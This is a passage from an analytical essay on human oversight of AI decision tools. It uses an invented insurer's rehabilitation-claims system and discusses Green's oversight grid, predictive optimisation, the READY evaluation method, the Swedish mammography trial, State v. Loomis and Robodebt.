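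Complementarity requires that people and AI make different mistakes and that someone know which to believe when they disagree. Suppose the insurer's system is right on 90% of claims and the nurse, working alone, is right on 85%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, both would be right on 765 and both wrong on 15. They would disagree on the other 220, with the system right on 135 and the nurse right on 85.

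If the nurse settled every disagreement correctly, the insurer would make only 15 mistakes, compared with 100 if it relied on the system alone. If the nurse settled each one by tossing a coin, the insurer would make 125. To improve on the system, the nurse has to settle more than 135 of the 220 disagreements correctly, or about 61%. So even when the nurse and the system are both good at the task and make different mistakes, their combined decisions can be worse than those of the better one alone.

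The most encouraging results come from combining several opinions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems diagnosed cases most reliably. People and AI systems made systematically different errors, so each could compensate for the other's failures. The cases were written descriptions, and the researchers caution that the result may not carry over to real patients. A group also differs from one nurse approving one system's output because it can outvote a member who is wrong, even if nobody knows in advance who that will be.

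A single reviewer is most likely to add something when they have information that the system lacks. A nurse who phones the patient's daughter may learn that the patient lives alone and sleeps upstairs. If the insurer gives the nurse only the records the system has already processed, and eight minutes to read them, the nurse will have fewer chances to catch the system's mistakes.

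## How to judge whether an AI system suits a task

The insurer named a nurse to check its system's recommendations, but it could first have asked whether such a system should influence rehabilitation decisions at all. *Task suitability* is how well a technology's abilities and failures match what a task requires. Before naming anyone to oversee a technology, an organisation can judge its suitability by working out what the task requires, how the technology fails, and whether people can notice and undo the failures.

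Deciding whether a patient needs two more weeks in a clinic requires knowing something about the patient's home. The insurer's system underestimates recovery times for patients who live alone. The resulting wrongful denials are hard to notice, because if a patient goes home too early and falls, the insurer records a new claim for a broken wrist, and nobody has a reason to connect it with the denial. They are also hard to undo, because the insurer can pay for the clinic later but the patient has already been hurt. A wrongful approval costs the insurer two weeks of fees and leaves the patient safe. The same system, with the same error rate, could therefore be suitable for approving claims quickly but not for recommending denials.

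### What people and machines do better

Researchers who study how people work with machines call the division of labour between them *function allocation*. The best-known method comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, in which ten researchers compared people with the machines of the time. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the resulting list and reproduces it in full.

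| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
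| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Following the list literally means automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. The insurer would give date checks to software and questions of medical necessity to the nurse, which is a reasonable start. But the comparison goes out of date. Fitts's group warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future, and machines now store far more information than people can. The list also doesn't cover work that people and machines both do badly, which may include predicting how a frail patient will cope alone at home.

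Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject this approach. (The title refers to the list's nickname, "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automating part of a job changes the rest of it, because people have to adapt their skills and routines. Checking an estimate is a different task from making one, and nobody at the insurer asked whether a nurse is good at checking. Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and machines work well together, instead of which of them should do each task.

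*The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes a related problem with comparing people and machines. Fitts's field aimed to use training, design and automation to make people as reliable as the machines it compared them with. An insurer makes a similar demand when it expects the nurse to read the sixtieth file as closely as the first.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory rather than a procedure for engineers. They argue that most automation can be explained by people automating a function when a machine does it better. This may be true, but it doesn't help the insurer much, because a theory of why companies automate denials doesn't show that they should. Dekker and Woods's question does address what the insurer should do, but the insurer can't work out how the nurse and the system should work together until it has some idea of what each will do. A sensible compromise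 is to divide the work provisionally, then judge the new tasks that the division creates, including the reviewer's.

### How failures spread

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce serious accidents however careful their operators are. A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It has *tight coupling* when each step leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to stop and think.

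In Perrow's scheme, a university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to sort out problems. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators face contradictory demands. They need freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but they also need strict central procedures because the process is fast. Adding a safety device may not help, because it can also interact with the other parts. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power but thought chemical plants and air travel were worth improving.

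The same properties that matter in a reactor affect how much harm a wrong recommendation does in a claims department. If a denial ends payment at once and the clinic discharges the patient that afternoon, the process is tightly coupled and an appeal comes too late. The same error does less damage if the insurer keeps paying until it has decided the appeal, because the process then has more slack. The insurer can make that change without changing the software.

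Complexity is harder to remove. If the insurer retrains its system on recent stays, the data will include stays cut short by the insurer's denials, and the next version may predict even shorter ones. A nurse reviewing a single file would not see this happening. Perrow gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling, so two careful analysts could classify the same claims process differently.

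The order of work also affects how errors spread. In *When Should AI Follow?*, Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) simulated pairs of agents, one representing a person and the other an AI system, in which the second agent builds on some of the first one's decisions. The pairs did best when the AI agent followed a high-performing human agent, whereas most organisations now have the AI go first. After a poor start, however, the AI agent tended to preserve the mistakes it inherited. The "AI" in this model is only a rule that gives equal weight to past decisions, so the result is a reason to test the order of work, but it isn't evidence about any real product.

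### Fit as users see it

Information systems researchers judge a technology's suitability by looking at people's everyday jobs. In *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, Goodhue and Thompson (1995) defined fit as the degree to which a technology helps a person perform their tasks. They argued that a technology improves performance only if people use it *and* it fits their tasks. High use alone is weak evidence that a technology helps, because employees may have no choice about using it. Their survey of more than 600 people in two companies moderately supported this argument.

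They measured fit by asking users whether, for example, the data were detailed enough, easy to find and available on time. Users are good judges of these things. A nurse knows better than any vendor whether the screen hides the physiotherapist's notes. But the nurse might also rate the system highly because it is quick and its recommendations sound plausible, without ever learning which patients fell at home.

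Ozer and Turetken (2026), in *Task AI Fit*, therefore separate perceived fit from actual fit. They expect people to rely on AI too much when they overestimate how well it suits a task, and to dismiss useful advice when they underestimate it. They have proposed an experiment but have no results yet. Few participants in the heart-sound trial reported the AI's decline, which gives some reason to expect that people will overestimate fit and rely on AI too much. So the insurer should ask nurses about the screen and the data, but check the predictions against what happened to patients.

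### Green's grid

Green offers governments a more direct way to decide whether to use an algorithm in a decision. He starts with "red lines", which are uses that governments should prohibit no matter how accurate the algorithm is or how well people oversee it. His examples are facial recognition and predictive policing, which many scholars and campaigners consider violations of basic rights. Better accuracy doesn't answer that objection, and it may make a surveillance tool more harmful.

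If no red line applies, an agency should assess both the decision and the algorithm. A decision needs *discretion* when someone must apply vague or conflicting goals to individual cases that are hard to classify in advance. An algorithm is *trustworthy* when rigorous tests on the task at hand show that it is accurate and fair, and when outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. The tests must also show that the outcome it predicts can be measured properly. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence. Trustworthiness in this sense does not depend on whether staff trust the algorithm, since people often distrust good algorithms and trust bad ones.

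| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **The algorithm is not trustworthy** | People make all or most of the decision. The algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
| **The algorithm is trustworthy** | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision. | People make all or most of the decision. The algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit. |

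Green would let an algorithm take the lead only in the bottom-left cell. People might supervise it, but he warns that too much involvement could make the decisions worse. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports this warning. Where AI was better than people, the two together performed about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone.

Green treats the need for discretion as a property of the decision, but he acknowledges that people have long disagreed about how much discretion officials should have. Officials are supposed to treat everyone alike, which favours rules, and also to respond to each person's circumstances, which favours judgement, and they cannot fully do both. A patients' group might want a firm rule that anyone who lives alone and has stairs gets two weeks, because it doesn't trust nurses to treat similar patients alike. That rule would turn a decision that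 needs much discretion into one that needs little. The insurer therefore partly chooses where its decision falls on the grid, and if it wants to automate, it has a reason to describe the decision as simpler than it is.

This is one reason Green proposes a two-stage process instead of leaving the choice to the agency. In the first stage, the agency writes a justification for using the algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. He suggests testing people and the algorithm together in a laboratory, first with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use it. The agency should also plan to monitor the results, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the policies he surveyed required tests of people and algorithms together before deployment.

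In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Departments there must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the City Council discusses the report in public before voting. For state and federal agencies, he would extend "notice and comment", in which agencies publish a proposed regulation, take comments and respond to them.

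The process would make the agency's leaders answer for choosing the algorithm. It would also be slow, and a council may struggle to judge technical evidence. A private insurer has no council to ask, but a regulator could require it to provide a similar justification before using AI in claim denials.

### Dividing the claim into tasks

"Reviewing a claim" is too broad to place on Green's grid, because it includes several tasks that need different amounts of discretion. For the invented insurer, they might look like this:

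| Task | Need for discretion | How a mistake comes to light | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the policy covers the treatment date | Little | Anyone can compare the date with the contract | Ordinary software decides, and staff handle disputes |
| Finding the relevant pages of the patient's record | Some | Someone reads the pages that the system left out | AI searches, and nurses check a sample of full records |
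| Predicting when the patient will walk safely | Little, once someone has defined "safely" | Someone finds out how patients manage at home | Nobody uses the prediction until tests against real outcomes support it |
| Judging whether more care is medically necessary | Much | A patient appeals, or another clinician reviews the file | A clinician decides |

Checking dates doesn't require AI, since a database can compare two dates. Some cases still require discretion, however. If a policy lapsed the day before treatment because the patient was in hospital and missed a payment, the software can correctly report that the cover had ended, but somebody has to decide whether to make an exception.

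Medical necessity is different because the clinician has to weigh the patient's safety, the doctor's opinion, the wording of the plan and the patient's wishes. Even an accurate prediction isn't enough to decide whether care is necessary. The insurer was wrong to let one system both make the prediction and recommend denial, because this made the judgement of necessity look like part of the forecast.

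Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, sort tasks by risk and complexity instead. They would let AI work alone on simple, low-risk tasks, where people can easily correct mistakes. On risky and complex tasks, a person would lead and the AI would criticise the person's work. The nurse would draft a decision about the patient's care, and the system would look for reasons it might be wrong. This is attractive for decisions about medical necessity, though the insurer would have to test it.

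Afroogh and colleagues also say that people should never work entirely without AI, because that wastes a useful resource. This is hard to accept because it contradicts both Green's advice to keep untrustworthy algorithms out of decisions that need discretion and a study that Afroogh and colleagues cite, which found that the best policy for some patients at intermediate risk was to avoid AI altogether.

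### The case against predicting individuals' futures

Some critics think a whole class of systems should count as unsuitable until someone shows otherwise. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise *predictive optimisation*, their term for using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction.

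The insurer's system is predictive optimisation, and so is a model that predicts each applicant's first-year grades so that a college can admit those with the best predictions. A fixed admissions rule about test scores is outside the definition because it involves no machine learning. So is a model that imitates past admissions officers, because it doesn't predict the future, and a model that ranks whole schools, because it makes no decision about individuals.

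Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight of the most consequential in detail. They identified seven recurring flaws.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from intervention | An accurate forecast doesn't show which action would help | A student may be likely to drop out only because they are moving to another city |
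| The target differs from the goal | Developers predict what they can measure | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| The population changes | The people in the training data differ from those the system assesses | In some places that used a bail tool, violent reoffending was over ten times rarer than in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Even complex models are not very accurate | A model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
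| Errors fall unequally on groups | No adjustment to the algorithm can satisfy every standard of fairness | COMPAS had different false-positive rates for different racial groups |
| People cannot contest decisions | Proper explanations and appeals use up the promised savings | Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People respond strategically | A measure becomes less informative once decisions depend on it | A proposed score for allocating kidneys gave patients a reason to neglect their own |

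The flaw of unequal error rates results partly from arithmetic. Suppose that half of one group of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, but only a fifth of another group of 1,000. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who would not have reoffended, or 40%. In the second, it wrongly flags 80 of 800, or 10%. The tool's flags are equally reliable for both groups, but people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group. Reviewers cannot remove this conflict by checking individual files more carefully.

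The difference between prediction and intervention matters most for the insurer. Its system learned from patients who had therapy in a clinic, so a forecast that someone will walk safely in four days may be accurate only if the therapy continues. Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which an algorithm learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of returning to hospital. Their risk was lower because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they received better care. Using the prediction to justify giving them less care would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

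Defenders of prediction reply that some decisions need only a forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose argument Wang and colleagues discuss, give the example of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, so a good forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real policy problem like this. Green mentions "pure prediction problems" as a suitable use for machine learning, so if Wang and colleagues are right, the bottom-left cell of his grid contains fewer tasks than it appears to. Most of the remaining tasks would be routine applications of rules, such as checking dates.

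Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. For Velogica, which assesses life insurance risk, all the evidence was partial, meaning that it came from similar systems or from the researchers' own analysis. They drew the flaws from past controversies and chose the systems for their importance, so the study doesn't show how common the flaws are in predictive systems generally. People who decide without a model also misjudge the future and rely on poor measures. Untrained volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did, which counts against COMPAS but doesn't show that judges do better than either.

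Wang and colleagues conclude that developers and the organisations using these systems should have to justify them, instead of leaving critics to prove harm each time, and they provide 27 questions to answer first. The case for strict scrutiny is stronger when a decision has severe consequences, imposes a burden, or leaves people no alternative. They would demand less of a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday. A private company normally gets more latitude than a government, but a patient recovering from an operation can't easily switch insurers, and the insurer's decision could lead to an injury.

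They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. One alternative for the insurer is to pay for two weeks for everyone in a defined category, such as patients over 75 who live alone. Such a rule would be crude, but patients could understand and challenge it. If the insurer still prefers prediction, it should test whether patients do as well when it uses the system as when it doesn't, and not just whether the forecasts are accurate. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) calls for this change of focus, from accuracy on an isolated prediction task to the effects of introducing the system.

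### Matching capability profiles to work

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to measure suitability by comparing an AI system's abilities with those a task requires. They use the example of a high jumper. You can't say much about the athlete's next jump if you know only that they cleared 85% of past ones, but if you know they can clear two metres, you can predict that they will fail at three.

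To profile the AI systems, researchers collected about 19,500 questions from existing tests and had two language models rate how much each question relied on abilities such as memory, language and planning. They then used a statistical model to estimate each system's level on eight dimensions from the questions that system got right and wrong.

To profile the work, the researchers surveyed employees in six fields, from warehousing to customer service, and kept 410 responses. Each employee chose their five most important activities and, for each one, designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most.

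The final step combines the two profiles. If *c* is a system's estimated level on an ability, on a logarithmic scale, and *w* is that ability's share of the points, the system's suitability for the activity is

log *S* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … .

This average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a task depends equally on language and planning. A system that scores 6 on language and 2 on planning averages 4, as does a system that scores 4 on both. If the task is impossible without decent planning, only the second system is useful. Prunty and colleagues include a setting that gives more weight to the weakest ability, but someone has to know that the task requires it.

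They profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. All six were strongest on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest on planning and on reasoning about objects and actions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between about 4.1 and 4.6 on all 18 activities, while the four weakest scored between 1.7 and 3.4. So the scores varied more between systems than between activities. In its present form, the method would help the insurer more in choosing a system than in choosing tasks for it.

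Prunty and colleagues present the scores as a way to choose what to pilot, and say the scores do not give the probability of success. The employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the task demanded. They may also have overlooked abilities that people use without thinking, such as keeping track of objects they can't see. The tests covered models on their own, mostly with text, but many organisations use agents whose tools and external memory make up for some weaknesses.

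### Testing the system together with its reviewers

A profile of the AI system leaves out the people who will check it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the system and its human checkers together. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and its lead researchers work at Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services to AI developers.

An organisation using READY first defines what counts as a correct result and how reliable the whole arrangement must be. It then runs the AI agent on representative cases and uses some of them to look for the cheapest *oversight policy* (a rule for which results go to a person) that meets the target. Next, it stops adjusting the policy and tests it on the cases it held back. The arrangement qualifies only if a cautious statistical estimate from those cases, and not just the average result, reaches the target.

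In the simplest version, the organisation accepts a result if the agent's stated confidence is high enough and otherwise sends it to a person. If it accepts a share *c* of the results, of which a fraction *a* are correct, and people get a fraction *h* of the remaining cases right, then overall reliability is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. One audit asked whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half the cases to choose each policy and half to test it. They aimed for 76% reliability and assumed human reviewers would get 90% of their cases right.

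| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability with review | Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Did not qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review because its confidence was a poorer guide to when it was wrong. GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy of all 16 systems but did not qualify. Its average was just above the target, but the cautious estimate was only 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only because a person reviewed every case. It reported just five levels of confidence, which left few possible cutoffs for deciding which cases to send for review.

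Chatrath and colleagues warn against reading too much into results at a single target. Two other systems were equally accurate on their own, but the one with the better confidence signal needed human review in 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the other, because none of the available cut-offs came close to the target.

The biggest weakness is that the reviewers' accuracy of 90% was assumed and never measured, and the cases that reach a person are likely to be the hard ones. If reviewers got only 70% of them right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. The assumption also limits what the arrangement can achieve. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person. This was almost inevitable, because Chatrath and colleagues added a safety margin of five points when choosing each policy, which raised the requirement to 90%, the highest accuracy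 the reviewers were assumed to reach.

The insurer could use READY's method with its own nurses and measure how often they are right. It would learn how many files to send them, and perhaps that eight minutes a file is too short. But a target of 76% allows almost one wrong result in four, which may be tolerable in a retrospective audit but not in a decision to end someone's care. Nobody reviews the cases that the policy accepts, either. An insurer might allow this for approvals, but California, for one, forbids it for denials based on medical necessity.

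### When the system changes

AI systems now improve within months, so an assessment can be out of date before an organisation finishes acting on it. The six systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled are no longer among the strongest. The researchers planned for this by profiling the systems separately from the demands of the work. Those demands change more slowly than the technology, so the insurer can test a new model without surveying its nurses again.

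Chatrath and colleagues set rules for when a test result no longer applies. If an organisation changes only its target or its estimate of what review costs, it can recalculate from the existing results. If it changes the definition of a correct result, it can rescore the old work if it kept enough of the record. If it changes the model, the tools or the kind of case, it has to run the tests again. An insurer that starts using its system for stroke patients therefore needs new evidence, even if the software is the same.

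Better models also weaken part of Green's argument. He argues that algorithms should not lead decisions that need discretion, partly because they follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to unusual cases. A language model that reads the whole file may well notice the stairs and the empty house, although nobody wrote a rule about them. If tests showed that it helped, the insurer could have good reason to use it in judging medical necessity. But somebody would still have to decide how much risk of a fall is acceptable to save two weeks of fees, and making the model more capable does not transfer that decision to the model or its vendor.

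## Naming a decider compared with judging the task

The patient's family could ask the insurer who is accountable for the denial, or whether the system's prediction should have influenced it at all. Designation settles the first question by naming the nurse. The second calls for suitability analysis, which would probably show that this system's prediction should not have been used. An insurer can get either question right and the other wrong. Replacing the nurse with a senior physician would not stop the system from underestimating recovery times for patients who live alone, and patients would still need somebody to question even if the insurer bought an excellent system.

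All four combinations occur in practice.

| | A person decides each case | Little or no review of each case |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool suits the task** | Breast screening in Sweden | Spam filtering |
| **The tool is doubtful or unsound** | Criminal sentencing in *State v. Loomis* | Australia's Robodebt scheme |

### The Swedish mammography trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could reduce that work without missing cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

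*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening process in which an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about a tenth of them, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the images before turning on the marks that highlighted suspicious areas. They then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, or sent a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were to recall the woman unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

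Radiologists in the trial therefore made every decision about recall. But the AI chose how many radiologists would look at each examination, and nobody approved that small decision.

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
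| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

In a trial of mammography screening, radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than with standard double reading, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The rate with AI support was 12% lower, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so they could conclude that AI support was not unacceptably worse, but not that it was better. ecancer's news report,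 *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents the 12% as a reduction that AI achieved, which the figures don't establish.

Gommers and colleagues also found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without. Part of this gap may come from how they counted cancers. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together totalled 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. AI-supported screening probably found some cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden for more than two years. Finding them early could save lives or lead to treatment that some women didn't need. Hernström and colleagues consider the extra cancers clinically relevant because they were mainly small invasive tumours and the least aggressive type of early cancer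 did not increase.

This is still much better evidence of suitability than most organisations have. It covers one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It doesn't show what the AI could do alone, because at least one radiologist read every woman's examination, and Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists. It also doesn't settle who should answer for a missed cancer. A radiologist who reads an examination alone no longer has a colleague who might notice a tumour they missed, and the hospital has to decide whether that radiologist is now fully responsible for missing it.

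### *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report in which COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor still used them to argue for a sentence. The judge cited them, along with the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation, and gave him six years in prison and five under supervision.

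Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the developer kept its formula secret, so he could not check the scores, and because the scores described groups of people rather than him and took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without a dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers about his criminal record that went into the scores, and could argue that the scores were wrong. The court said group data would be a problem if it determined the sentence, but a judge could weigh it with everything else. It also said that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate.

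The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have found racial disparities. They must also warn that nobody has validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that it was built for prison and probation staff rather than for sentencing.

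These warnings amount to an unfavourable suitability analysis. The court called risk scores a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because predicting future crimes doesn't help a judge decide how much punishment someone deserves for a past one. But it let judges see the scores and trusted them to give the scores the right weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. She also thought the court was wrong to refuse a brief from the developer.

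Green thinks the court's reasoning is circular. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS. But a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them. If judges may use it only to confirm what they would have decided anyway, they have no reason to use it.

He is right about the court's reason for upholding this sentence, but the charge is less convincing against its rule as a whole. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the scores in setting conditions of supervision, such as drug tests, where the scores could affect the outcome. It also allowed judges to use them to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to reconcile with its ban on using them to decide whether to imprison someone. The two rules would be consistent if judges could use a low score to keep someone out of prison but not a high score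 to send someone there, but the court did not draw that distinction.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack drew a different distinction in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. It is hard to see how anyone could check which of the two a judge had done. The trial judge's assurance doesn't help much, since people often fail to notice how much advice has influenced them, as happened with the analysts in Anthropic's trial.

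### Spam filters

Email providers filter spam without asking a person to approve each decision, and few people object. The task needs little discretion, and users can notice and undo most mistakes by looking in the junk folder. Reviewing every message would also be far too expensive and would invade users' privacy. If a hospital's 5,000 employees each received 100 messages a day and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, the hospital would need about 174 full-time reviewers.

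Somebody still has to be responsible for the filter. The hospital's head of IT can do this by choosing it, monitoring complaints and replacing it, without being in the loop for any message.

The same filter could be unsuitable for a different mailbox. If patients have a deadline for emailing appeals to the insurer, a patient may lose care because an appeal sat unread in a junk folder. The insurer might then need to have someone check the folder daily, or acknowledge every appeal so that a patient who hears nothing knows to call.

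### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly received too much. Mortgage Business reports that between July 2015 and November 2019 the government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. The scheme used data matching and simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but it is a good example of automating an unsound method.

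Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed the method for a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). As ANU Reporter explains, the government averaged a person's income over the whole financial year, compared the average with what the person had reported while receiving benefits, and treated the difference as a sign of overpayment. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then received benefits from January to June and truthfully reported earning nothing. The average over the year's 26 fortnights is A$1,000, so the student would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, even though all the data were correct.

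Whiteford points out in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Students were especially likely to be affected, because Australia's tax year and academic year start at different times.

The government had also removed most of the people who might have noticed the problem. According to Information Age, it wanted to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission concluded "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

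A named caseworker would have caught the mistake if able to ask the student for payslips, but would have signed the same debt if instructed to treat the average as proof. Using the average would still have been unlawful, because the method did not follow the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to an overview of the inquiry's findings from APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator.

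None of the inquiry's 57 recommendations requires a person to approve each automated decision. Those on automation call for a clear way to seek review, plain explanations, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body to audit the systems. Others would require new proposals to include a statement of whether they need a change in the law, and managers to consult front-line staff when designing programmes. In its response, the Australian Government promised that humans would be "put back at the centre" of services. A caseworker signing averaged debts would be enough to meet the least demanding reading of that promise.

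In *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney thinks the reforms give individuals more protection but do little about the structural reasons governments build such schemes. Better suitability analysis might have the same weakness, because a government that badly wants to save money can ignore an unfavourable analysis or not ask for one.

### Green's legitimation argument

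Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm, because it makes faulty tools look acceptable. His argument has four steps:

1. Officials and vendors offer human review as the cure for a tool's faults.
2. Review does not reliably cure them.
3. So a rule requiring review lowers scrutiny of the tool without making it much safer.
4. When the tool does harm, the rule directs blame to the reviewer and away from those who chose or built it.

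There is good evidence for the first step. The officials who ran the Allegheny child welfare tool expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff would use their own discretion. *Loomis* is another example.

The second step is true if "reliably" means often enough to depend on, since reviewers in experiments catch some errors and miss many. Green acknowledges a study in which Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. He also argues that overrides are the wrong remedy even when they work. If a tool is so inaccurate that staff often have to override it, or if it leaves out something important, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

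Green's remedy sometimes asks too much of developers. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS about 10% of the time, because of circumstances the tools do not take into account. A developer can't anticipate all of these. The insurer could add a question about stairs to its system, but another patient's difficulty might be a broken lift or a daughter who has just moved abroad. Having a nurse ask may be cheaper than continuing to add questions. The remedy makes more sense when a tool repeatedly misses the same thing.

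The third step is the weakest because it is a causal claim. Green's examples show that officials cite human review when defending a tool, but not that they would have scrutinised the tool more closely or rejected it without that defence. Robodebt is a reason to doubt the claim, since the government adopted an unsound method with very little human review and defended it for years. The rule in *Loomis* also increased scrutiny in one respect, by requiring that judges receive warnings they had not received before. Researchers could test the claim properly by comparing what agencies bought before and after a rule required human review.

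Green supports the fourth step with cases like the Detroit arrest and with Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Robodebt offers a rough contrast. There were few caseworkers to blame, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) examined the conduct of a former minister and five senior officials, all referred to it by the Royal Commission. One case can't show that caseworkers would have been blamed if there had been more of them, but the outcome is what Green would expect.

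Green also has an argument that doesn't depend on the second step. If a tool is unjust even when accurate, as he believes of police facial recognition, then better review makes matters worse, because it is harder to argue that the police should not use the tool at all once someone is reliably correcting its mistakes. This persuades only people who already agree that the tool is unjust, but for them even the best reviewer would not make the tool acceptable.

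### Replies to Green

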